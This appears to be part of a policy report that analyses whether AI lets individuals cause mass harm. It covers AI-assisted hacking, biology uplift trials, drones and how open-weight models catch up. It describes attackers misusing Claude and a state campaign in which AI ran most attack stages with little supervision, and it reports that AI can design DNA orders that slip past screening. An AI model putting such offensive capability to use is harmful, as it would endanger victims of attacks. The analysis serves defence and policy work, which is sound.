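Anthropic has better data than the press on how hackers use its models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and scores each by the attacker's threat, the help that AI gave and the possible damage. The share of attackers at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, and the accounts may not be typical, because the researchers chose ones whose activities they could describe in detail.

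An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the other parts of the risk score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. But most attackers used AI to prepare. Only 54 of the 832 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, and those 54 had unusually high risk scores.

Newer models may narrow the gap in skill further. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and released only to selected organisations. CyberScoop reports that the model improved the performance of both complete beginners and apprentice-level users, and brought the two groups closer together. Karpathy similarly argues that AI gives most to people who lack expertise. But the tests provide little evidence of how beginners using Mythos compare with experts using it, and experts work for states and large gangs.

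### Why investment can help attackers first

Defenders can buy AI as well. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) showed in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that growing investment by both sides can favour attackers at first and defenders later.

A border illustrates their reasoning. If a country has soldiers for only half its border, an invader can send its forces through the undefended half. Doubling both armies can more than double the defender's security, because the defender can then cover the whole border. Searching for software flaws is similar. When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, and the attacker can use the ones the defender missed. Once the defender has found nearly all of them, the attacker has few left to use, however good its tools are.

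Garfinkel and Dafoe count the flaws that only the attacker has found. If a program has N flaws, the attacker finds a share a of them and the defender finds a share d, the expected number is

flaws only the attacker knows = N × a × (1 − d)

If attackers and defenders each independently find a share p of 100 flaws, attackers will find on average 100 × p × (1 − p) flaws that defenders miss. That number is 9 when p is 10%, peaks at 25 when p is 50%, and falls to about 5 at 95% and 1 at 99%. A tool that raised both sides from 10% to 50% would therefore help attackers, while one that raised both from 50% to 99% would help defenders.

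An average of one missed flaw still leaves the defender at risk. If each side finds or misses each flaw independently, an attacker at the 99% level has about a 63% chance of knowing at least one flaw that the defender missed. At the 99.9% level, that chance is about 10%. A single flaw may not be enough to get into a well-run network with several layers of protection, but a careless company may have only one layer.

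Garfinkel and Dafoe make three simplifying assumptions:

- What one side finds has no connection with what the other side finds.
- Nobody adds new flaws during the period.
- Each side's finds grow in proportion to its effort until it has found everything.

Changing the first assumption tends to help defenders. If both sides use similar AI models, they may find the same flaws, leaving fewer that only the attacker knows about. In the extreme case, where both sides find the same 50 of 100 flaws, the number known only to the attacker falls from 25 to zero.

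### What slow repair and new code change

The formula also treats a flaw as harmless as soon as the defender finds it. In practice, someone has to write a fix, test it and install it on every machine. If only a share f of the flaws that defenders find are repaired before attackers can use them, the number of usable flaws becomes 100 × p × (1 − f × p).

| Share of flaws each side finds | Defenders repair all they find | They repair 90% | They repair half |
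|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 27.5 | 37.5 |
| 95% | 5 | 14 | 50 |
| 99% | 1 | 11 | 50 |

In the last column, better tools never help the defenders. The number of usable flaws starts to fall only once p passes 1 / (2f), and if f is a half or less, p cannot pass that point even when both sides find everything. So on this simple model, better tools start to help defenders only if they repair in time more than half of the flaws they find, and even at 90% they remain far from safe. The real situation may be worse, because attackers can learn about a flaw from its published fix, as the Firefox experiment showed.

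New code has a similar effect. If a company releases a program with 100 new flaws and checks it a month later, attackers who can find 95% of them have 95 to choose from during that month. If the company runs an equally good search before release and repairs everything it finds, only five flaws remain, though attackers find nearly all of them. Defenders can see the code first, but this helps only if they check it before release. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win clearly in the long run if their tools can find the large majority of flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

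Who wins the race also depends on which side AI speeds up more. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), attacker and defender each take a random time to reach a flaw, and the attacker decides how hard to search after seeing the defences. Suppose an attacker needs 30 days on average to find and use a flaw, and a defender needs 10 to find and repair it. The attacker then finishes first 25% of the time. If AI makes both ten times faster, that share doesn't change. But if the attacker's time drops to 3 days and the defender's only to 7, because people still have to test and install the fix, the attacker finishes first 70% of the time.

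### The argument that defenders eventually win

Anthropic expects defenders to have the advantage after a dangerous transition. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) reports that Mythos found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model in the evening to find a serious flaw and had a working attack by morning. In a test on an older version of Firefox, Mythos produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous model had produced two in several hundred attempts.

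Carlini and colleagues compare Mythos with fuzzers, programs that find flaws by feeding software huge amounts of random input. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but developers now routinely use them to protect important software. Carlini and colleagues expect language models to follow the same path because defenders can direct more resources efficiently and fix flaws before new code is released. They think the world will end up more secure, but that "the transitional period will be fraught".

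Anthropic gave Mythos to selected companies and open-source developers first, in a programme called Project Glasswing, to help defenders get ahead. It hopes this will lead to a "durable advantage" for defenders. Anthropic sells the model, so it has reason to stress both how powerful Mythos is and how well defenders will fare. But defenders have real advantages. They can read their own code, and one fix can reach millions of computers overnight, which has no close equivalent in biology.

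The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in Schneier on Security's *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* that defenders also have an advantage, because it is easier for an AI system to find a flaw for repair than to find one and turn it into an attack. The company Aisle reproduced Anthropic's findings with older, cheaper models that anyone can use, so defenders didn't need Mythos to find those flaws. But Schneier expects this advantage to shrink as models improve, and the cheap attacks that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built against Firefox suggest that it is already shrinking.

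If Anthropic is right, lone hackers will have a temporary advantage that ends because developers repair the software, not because companies make full use of AI.

### Finding flaws faster than people repair them

Early results from Glasswing suggest that repair is the bottleneck. In April, Anthropic said that developers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the possible flaws it had found. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by 2 November Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings and only 217 repairs. In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 repairs. Even among the 7,349 findings Anthropic had made public, developers had repaired about 3%, far below the half that the simple model requires.

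VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, probably makes the situation look worse than it is. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the public record covers only open-source software. Companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can quietly repair the flaws they find in their own products. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the whole project had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, so outsiders can see only part of the project's work. VulnCheck itself traced 442 entries in the standard public catalogue of flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of repairs in Anthropic's record.

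Some of the findings may also not need fixing. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine. If that pattern were common, the low repair rate would be less worrying, but the headline numbers would also overstate what Glasswing achieved.

Attackers have used only two of the 442 catalogued flaws, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. That could be right, but defenders found all 442, and in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model the most important flaws are those that only attackers have found. A more informative figure is the number of findings that Anthropic marked as duplicates, which rose from 2 to more than 1,600 between September and November. VulnCheck attributes the rise to other people finding and repairing flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. If different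 searchers tend to find the same flaws, defenders who repair quickly benefit, but unrepaired flaws become more dangerous because attackers will probably find them too.

### Old systems, poor organisations and states

Many attackers don't need a secret flaw. In a laboratory test by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, an AI hacking tool took over an outdated server in 35 minutes for €2, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026). Software developers' fixes can protect a server only after somebody installs them. Attackers can also deceive employees or steal their passwords, which Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model doesn't cover.

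*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) questions whether every organisation will invest as the model requires. Large technology companies probably will, but many "trailing-edge" organisations may not. Suppose attackers can find 95% of the flaws in a small clinic's software, while the clinic, with no security staff, deals with 10% of them. By Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula, attackers would have about 86 usable flaws out of 100. If a software company checks and updates the clinic's systems for it, the clinic might do nearly as well as a bank. The outcome for poor organisations may depend more on whether their suppliers deliver updates automatically than on their own budgets.

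A large investment in defence can also lose value as attackers respond to it. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) describes attackers who aim their AI at whatever defences they meet. If a company becomes good at detecting intruders, for example, attackers invest in evading detection. The company can reduce the loss of value by attacking its own systems first, but it can't eliminate it. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result can still hold where a repair removes a flaw completely, but it is weaker for defences that rely on recognising suspicious behaviour.

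States gain from the same tools, and may gain more. In November 2025, Anthropic exposed an espionage campaign that had compromised governments and important infrastructure in several countries. The group behind it was the highest-scoring attacker in Guru and colleagues' study. OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that AI automated 80–90% of the hands-on work. The group used about as many techniques as many medium-risk attackers, but it stood out because it had built a system that let AI link the stages of an attack with little supervision.

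IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* adds that more computing power improves performance on complex hacking tasks, which favours attackers with large budgets. A lone hacker may therefore become far more dangerous to a retailer without getting any closer to matching a state's hackers. Free software narrows the gap somewhat. Miessler has catalogued 154 free programs for running AI attacks and found that 26 groups had used 14 of them in real operations. But a state can use the same programs and run thousands more agents.

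### Whether a breach amounts to power

By the definitions used here, most of these attacks show power to harm. Whoever broke into the Mexican government's systems couldn't make its officials obey, and the government continued to function. Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, said the attackers could just as easily have deleted all the data and left the systems beyond recovery. That would have done enormous damage without giving the attackers any authority.

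Extortion comes closer to power over other people. Someone who locks a hospital's records can make its managers pay, but usually only once and only while the records stay locked. An attacker who wanted lasting control would have to keep their access secret or keep renewing the threat while the victim rebuilt its systems and the police looked for them.

Stolen data is also more useful to an institution than to an individual, so a state can gain more power from it even when both can steal equally well. A lone thief with 195 million records can sell them or use them to create false identities. A foreign intelligence service could use the same records to find officials with money problems and send people to recruit them.

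Money is the most likely way for a lone hacker to turn damage into lasting power. One hacker Fagerland observed tried to use AI agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. A large enough theft could pay for employees or political influence, although the thief would have to hide where the money came from.

Even without any of this, an attacker can cause losses far greater than what the attack cost. If each of the 100 companies in the October case had spent $20,000 investigating the break-in and checking its systems, together they would have spent $2 million, or $400 for every dollar of the $5,000 the hacker spent on AI. The $20,000 is an invented figure, but even at $1,000 per company, the victims would have spent 20 times as much as the attacker.

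### What would show the balance turning

The number of reported attacks is a poor indicator of the balance between attack and defence, because it could rise through better detection or fall because reporters had lost interest. The number of flaws that AI finds is also ambiguous, since a large number could mean that defenders are making progress or that software is very insecure. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that tools for finding flaws help both attackers and defenders, and that how to steer the balance towards safety remains an open question.

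A better test would be to hire security testers every six months to attack a random sample of consenting organisations with the best publicly available agents. If defenders were gaining, the share of successful attacks would fall even as the agents improved. The October hacker entered roughly one company for every 12 sites tried, but those weren't a random sample. Testers should record both the cost and the hours of agent work per successful attack, because cheaper AI could make break-ins cheaper even as they became harder.

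Repair times would give an earlier signal of whether defenders are gaining or losing. They would be gaining if developers fixed most serious flaws, and users installed the updates, before attackers could build a working attack. They would be losing if the list of unrepaired flaws kept growing, as Anthropic's public record did in autumn 2026, and attackers began to use many of those flaws.

A single verdict on the balance across the whole internet could hide large differences. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense’s Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* separates five levels for judging the balance, from a single system under threat to the internet as a whole. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that an overall verdict is useful, since defenders should try to improve their position whichever side is ahead. The most useful figures for judging individual power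 would be losses by size of victim and by type of attacker. If losses to lone hackers fell at banks but kept rising at clinics and town councils, individuals would still have a great deal of power to harm, but mostly against people whose protection nobody had paid for.

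## Whether AI lets a few people cause mass physical harm

A deadly epidemic does permanent harm, whereas a hacked clinic can often restore its records from a backup. A few people could in principle kill more with biology than by any other means. But biology is also where sceptics have their best reason to doubt that AI would help, because the work requires tacit knowledge. Researchers have tested whether AI helps by having beginners do laboratory work with and without it.

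### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial, which the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The tasks imitated the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. A random half of the participants could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests switched off. Both groups received safety training but no instruction in how to do the tasks.

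The trial found no evidence that AI helped beginners complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four (P = 0.759).

The trial is only weak evidence that AI didn't help, though, because just nine people succeeded. If two more people with AI had finished, their group would have been ahead. The data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the work was much harder than they or outside forecasters expected. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of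 detecting it. The result is still strong evidence that mid-2025 models didn't make the work easy, since about 95% of the people who had them failed.

Results on the individual tasks were more favorable to AI. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference was significant, but when researchers make many comparisons, one can easily reach significance by chance. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI raises the chance of success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with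 a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The AI group did worst where the models made mistakes. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a list, and the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. The AI group asked for supplies sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. By the end, the AI group found AI less useful than they had in the second week, while the internet group had become more convinced that AI would have helped them.

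Real attackers would have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join all the steps together without attracting attention, none of which the trial required. But they could also make the work easier by studying at home, asking friends or taking a year, and they would have newer models. The participants began with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks.

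Anthropic's own estimate from the same period sounds much more alarming, but it partly overlaps with Hong and colleagues' finding. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that by mid-2025 the company's measurements suggested AI might be doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. A doubling is within Hong and colleagues' range for a typical task, and only a tripling is outside it. In one Anthropic trial, published in May 2025, people using Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as people with only the internet, though they had to write plans, not carry them out.

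### What developers found later in 2026

No comparable laboratory trial of late-2026 models has appeared. Developers have mostly relied on tests of knowledge, expert opinion and planning exercises.

In its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether the model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The company acts as if the model could. It also concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from later that month, reaches the same two judgements.

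Biology experts who tried to misuse Mythos 5.1 under controlled conditions gave its help a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. A 2 means that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. No expert has given any Anthropic model the top score, which is for insights that only a world-leading specialist could offer. Reviewers also found figures that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and others that proved to be guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, but others carried them forward. An attacker without training may therefore get a confidently worded plan that doesn't work and be unable to tell.

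AI seemed to help more in a harmless exercise where teams of biologists and AI specialists had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. On every measure, the best team without a plant specialist beat one of the teams that had one, and seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But all of the biologists had PhDs. AI seems fairly good at helping trained scientists work in a neighbouring field, and that kind of help would have made a mathematician like Kaczynski more dangerous.

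By November the numbers had risen again, according to Anthropic results quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) from a similar exercise on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders thought that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model stays below Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, but complains that the company hasn't explained what score would cross it. He also doubts that exercises like this would reveal a sudden jump in ability soon enough.

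Other developers' findings are similar or less informative. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra's biological and chemical risk as "High", which is below the level at which a model could create a new deadly virus entirely on its own. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans with either the company's new model or an existing one, Kimi K3. The difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant. Even a clear result would have shown only whether the new model was more dangerous than one people could already use. If every developer compares its model with the last one released, small increases in risk could add up to a large one that no trial measured. Reflection's laboratory trials are at an early stage.

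Records of what people ask AI for suggest that worrying requests come from trained users. McPhillips (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic found about 35 potentially worrying research efforts in 30 days. The people in its five published cases were working scientists, some of whom had hidden the purpose of their work, and the company couldn't tell whether any of them meant harm. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported* that one of them had wanted help with a grant application. Someone secretly planning an attack would be unlikely to apply for a grant. Such records might still miss a lone beginner, because a beginner's questions look like a student's.

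### Why knowledge tests and laboratory tests disagree

The AI model o3 beat most expert virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test, but METR (2026), an evaluation group, explains that it remained unclear whether a beginner could use that knowledge to do laboratory work. SecureBio has since found that a model it tested before release in 2026 outscored every specialist in the comparison.

Beginners do benefit from that knowledge when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 people without biology training on questions and programming tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). Older models helped much less, even on written tasks. In an OpenAI test described in the same review, GPT-4 gave 100 participants a small improvement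 at most.

| Study | Participants | Work | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test of GPT-4 | 100 people | Written answers | Small gain at most, not significant |
| Hong and colleagues, mid-2025 models | 153 beginners | Laboratory tasks | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% without AI |
| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 beginners | Questions and programming | 4.16 times as accurate |

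Part of the gap arises because experts write the knowledge tests, so each question contains the relevant facts in the right technical terms. A beginner looking at a dish of dying cells may not know which facts matter, or even that the cells are dying. Hong and colleagues found that people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, which suggests that limited access wasn't the only thing holding them back. The beginners without AI also had eight weeks to look things up and watch videos, so they could slowly learn some of what AI supplied at once.

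Experts also disagree about whether the burden of proof falls on those who say AI helps or those who say it doesn't. The usual statistical test in a trial assumes that AI makes no difference unless the data would be unlikely if that were true. A company deciding whether to add safeguards may instead assume that AI helps until tests show otherwise. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several developers released models with extra protections in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Someone could accept the results of the Active Site trial and still agree with those developers, because the trial would miss a doubling nearly two times in three and so rules out very little.

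Better laboratory skill wouldn't raise the risk of an attack in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future version of the trial found that AI multiplied success by five. That seems reasonable, since an attacker also needs materials, secrecy, a way to spread the disease and the wish to kill. But it is only a guess, as the forecasters had no past AI-assisted epidemics to learn from.

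A more useful trial would compare people at several levels of training, using current models, since most of the experts Transformer interviewed worried more about skilled attackers than unskilled ones. The anthrax letters of 2001, the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, fit that worry. The FBI concluded that an army scientist who worked with anthrax sent them, although some people dispute its finding. The letters killed five people, so expertise alone didn't cause mass death.

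### Why biology may favour attackers for longer

Unlike anthrax, which doesn't normally pass from one person to another, a contagious disease can keep spreading without further effort from the attacker after the first few infections, while the defenders' effort has to grow with the epidemic. If 100 people are infected and the number doubles every four days, there will be about 100,000 cases after 40 days and about 100 million after 80, unless people change their behaviour or governments act.

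Defenders have to identify the disease, develop a vaccine, manufacture billions of doses and persuade people to take them. In the COVID-19 pandemic, 326 days passed between the publication of the virus's genetic sequence and the first approval of a fully tested vaccine, a record for speed. AI may shorten the design stage further, but that stage took only days for the first COVID-19 vaccines, and the rest of the time went to trials, manufacturing and vaccination. Many governments and vaccine makers now aim for 100 days, which would still be too slow to stop the epidemic in the example without other measures.

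Defenders in biology can't copy an injection the way a company copies a software update. But they have an advantage that programmers lack, because an attacker needs physical materials and comparatively few companies sell some of the most important ones.

### Screening, early warning and cleaner air

DNA suppliers are the clearest example. Laboratories order custom DNA for ordinary research, and suppliers can screen each order for dangerous sequences and check who the customer is, but many don't do this well enough. Amodei cites an MIT experiment in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled a test order containing sequences from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people. A customer would still have to turn the DNA into a working virus, which the Active Site trial suggests is hard for beginners. But the experiment shows that a safeguard many people assume exists was mostly missing.

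Screening works only if nearly every supplier does it, since a refused customer can try another company. This is a strong argument for requiring it by law. Transformer reported in February 2026 that no one in the United States was legally required to screen. President Biden had ordered screening for federally funded researchers, but President Trump replaced the order with a broader plan, and the deadline for the plan's details passed without their release. Two senators, one from each party, had just introduced a bill to require screening. Screening software also has to keep improving. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents already do better than the median expert at designing orders that screening would miss.

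Early warning could matter nearly as much. Health agencies can sequence the genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers and look for anything growing fast, including diseases no doctor has recognised. In the example above, noticing the epidemic at 1,000 cases instead of 100,000 would give defenders almost four more weeks. Such programmes cover few places, and many look only for known diseases. American capacity has also shrunk. The Trump administration laid off nearly a quarter of the federal health department's staff in 2025, according to Transformer.

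Cleaner indoor air has the attraction of working before anyone knows what the disease is. Better ventilation and filters remove airborne germs, and far-ultraviolet lamps kill them at a wavelength that seems to do little damage to skin and eyes. Suppose each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others. To stop the epidemic from growing, defenders must prevent a share of infections equal to

share = 1 − 1/R

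where R is the number each person infects, so here they must prevent 60%. If clean air prevented only 40%, R would fall to 1.5 and the epidemic would continue, but much more slowly. In the tenth round of infection, one original case would lead to about 58 new ones instead of about 9,500. That would give time to produce a vaccine.

In a room-sized test chamber in 2022, British researchers found that such lamps reduced airborne bacteria by over 90%. But few buildings have them, and scientists are still studying side effects such as the ozone they produce. Fitting out schools, trains and offices would take years and would help only against diseases that spread through the air. Even if every technique worked, biology could therefore favour attackers for many years, because somebody has to pay for the equipment and install it. Governments could start now. David Manheim told Transformer that most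 of what would reduce the risk has nothing to do with AI.

### Drones and selective violence

Small groups can already use drones to kill at a distance without rare scientific skill, and Fishman thinks people have neglected drones because of the attention on plagues. He argues that AI will let ever smaller groups use violence more selectively. Most terrorists want to kill particular people or kinds of people for a political reason, and they don't need a weapon of mass destruction for that.

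Terrorists have long made up for poor technology with ambushes and followers willing to die. A weapon that travels to its target by itself reduces the need for such followers. If Fishman is right, AI would help a small violent group in roughly the way Ball fears it could help a ruler, by replacing people who might refuse. Fishman also expects that the group wouldn't need a frontier model, because free open-weight models that run on simple devices will be good enough for attackers who don't mind mistakes. He therefore cares less about how much AI improves experts' abilities than about how much it improves everyone else's.

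Armed groups have used small drones for about a decade, mostly with human pilots. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point says discussion of terrorists and drones began in 2014, and describes the Islamic State's use of drones in Iraq. In 2016, Kurdish fighters brought down one of the group's drones, which then exploded and killed two of them. In 2018, attackers in Caracas flew two armed drones towards President Nicolás Maduro during a speech, missing him but injuring several soldiers. In October 2023, drones killed more than 80 people at a military academy in Homs, Syria. The government blamed armed groups, but nobody claimed responsibility.

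The Islamic State was close to being a state at the time, with territory, workshops and thousands of fighters, so its record is weak evidence of what a few people could do on their own. The Caracas attack is probably a better guide, and it suggests that a small group can get a weapon near a president but may well fail to hit him.

States can do far more with the same machines:

| | A few people | A state |
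|---|---|---|
| Supply | A handful of drones, hard to replace | Thousands or millions from factories |
| Knowledge of targets | Public information | Spies, satellites and informers |
| Likely targets | Individuals and unprotected crowds | Armies, airfields and power stations |
| What holds them back | Police, lack of skill, accidents | Enemy defences, law, political cost |

In June 2025, Ukraine damaged or destroyed dozens of Russian military aircraft with small drones hidden in trucks. The drones used ordinary commercial parts, and the Combating Terrorism Center points out that anyone can obtain such technology. But Ukraine's security service spent about 18 months preparing the operation inside Russia. A small group could buy the parts more easily than it could plan such an attack.

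The gap in numbers is even larger. The Cipher Brief describes a $1 billion Pentagon programme to field tens of thousands of cheap attack drones, and Ukraine reported making about two million drones in 2024. Measured by leverage, states have gained far more from drones than lone individuals, who have gained a little. But a small group's absolute power to harm has still grown, because a group with ten drones might now kill a minister it could not have killed 20 years ago.

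In the Combating Terrorism Center's *From the Editors*, the technology writer David Hambling warns that there is no single good defence against drones, even on a battlefield. Protecting a city in peacetime is harder, because guards are less ready and the law may not let them shoot a drone down or jam its signals. Fishman recommends that likely targets copy some of the simpler defences used in Ukraine, such as jamming and physical barriers. Governments can protect a parliament building this way, but hardly every market and school.

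AI could also help the police. CSIS expects the technologies that empower extremists to strengthen counterterrorism too, often with a substantial loss of privacy. Drone attackers have to buy parts, practise flying and store explosives, so they leave more for investigators to find than many hackers do.

A few people with drones are therefore unlikely to kill on the scale of an epidemic. If ten drones each killed two people, the attack would be a national tragedy with 20 deaths. The political effects could be much larger, which is why Fishman thinks selective violence deserves more attention. In 1914, Gavrilo Princip killed an archduke and his wife with a pistol. The killings started a crisis in which governments mobilised their armies, which Princip could not have done himself, and within six weeks most of Europe's great powers were at war.

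## How limits on dangerous individuals can concentrate power

Governments that fear a few people could start an epidemic or launch a drone attack have good reason to watch everyone and to control who gets the best AI. But the officials and executives who ran such controls would be well placed to stage the insider coups that Davidson and Hadshar describe. Giving everyone the best AI would weaken those insiders but also equip the attackers.

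The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson say free societies exist in a "narrow corridor" between a state too weak to keep order and one too strong for its citizens to resist. Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier applied the idea to AI in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025). They expect AI to push societies towards one extreme or the other, according to One Percent Rule's *Will AGI destabilize liberal institutions?*. Even the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, couldn't watch every citizen at once, but AI could let a government do so. If AI also gives criminals and companies abilities that only states used to have, governments could lose control instead.

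*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) gives examples of both failures. Iran left the corridor after 1979 and China after 1949 because each country's state came to dominate society. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has a weak state and a weak society, scoring only 3.2 on each, while Britain and the United States end up inside the corridor. The scores come from a language model that was probably trained on Acemoglu and Robinson's work, so they are weak evidence for their theory.

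A country could fail to stop dangerous individuals and also give its government too much power. For example, its police might be unable to stop a hacker from robbing hospitals while its intelligence service reads every citizen's messages.

### Why dangerous abilities spread

Restricting a dangerous ability is easiest while only a few companies can afford to build it. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this doesn't last. They treat a model's performance p as a function of the money i that a developer spends on computing power to train it:

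p = f(i)

The function f improves over time because chips get cheaper and better algorithms need fewer calculations. Training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Computing power per dollar was doubling about every two years, and better algorithms were halving the computing needed for this task every nine months. Together, those trends imply a 160-fold fall in cost over four years, close to the actual 200-fold fall.

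As training costs fall, more people can reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Everyone can also get better performance for the same money, which they call the performance effect. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that costs $1 billion to train, and costs fall tenfold each year. A company with $10 million can match that model after two years, and a club with $100,000 can match it after four. By then, a company that still spends $1 billion has a model that would have cost $10 trillion at the start, and it may have found new dangers.

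Dangerous AI abilities will probably appear first in large companies, where governments know to look for them, and then spread to almost everyone. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest AI spenders can address the worst risks, but perhaps only for a time. The abilities will spread sooner if a company publishes its model or a spy steals it.

### How far open-weight models are behind

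Most attackers will never train their own model, but they can download an open-weight one. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed models is therefore a good guide to how soon a developer loses control of a new ability.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest figure for how far open-weight models trail closed ones in general ability. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, meaning that a publicly available closed model had first reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used a different index and found an average lag of four months between January and May.

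Open-weight models seem to be further behind in hacking. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, tested the leading open-weight model in October. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI used 70 short tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks, but on the long attack it only matched a model released nearly seven months earlier. The simulated network had no human defenders.

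The lag may keep shrinking. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, estimates in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open-weight models would close Mozilla's estimated 4.4-month lag in about 11 months. They will probably take longer, because their developers learn a lot from closed models and can't imitate one that doesn't exist yet. Closed models can also improve suddenly. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and didn't know whether open-weight developers would repeat them as quickly.

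All these figures compare models that outsiders can use or test. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the figures understate insiders' lead.

### What defenders can do with a few months

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this delay an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She describes it as a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. Defenders can use it to repair software, stockpile protective equipment or plan how to restore essential services after an attack.

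How much a few months help depends on how fast defenders work. If they always take the same time to repair half of the remaining flaws, then

share still unrepaired = (1/2)^(lag / time to repair half)

The table shows what share of the known flaws would remain when an open-weight model that could exploit them arrived.

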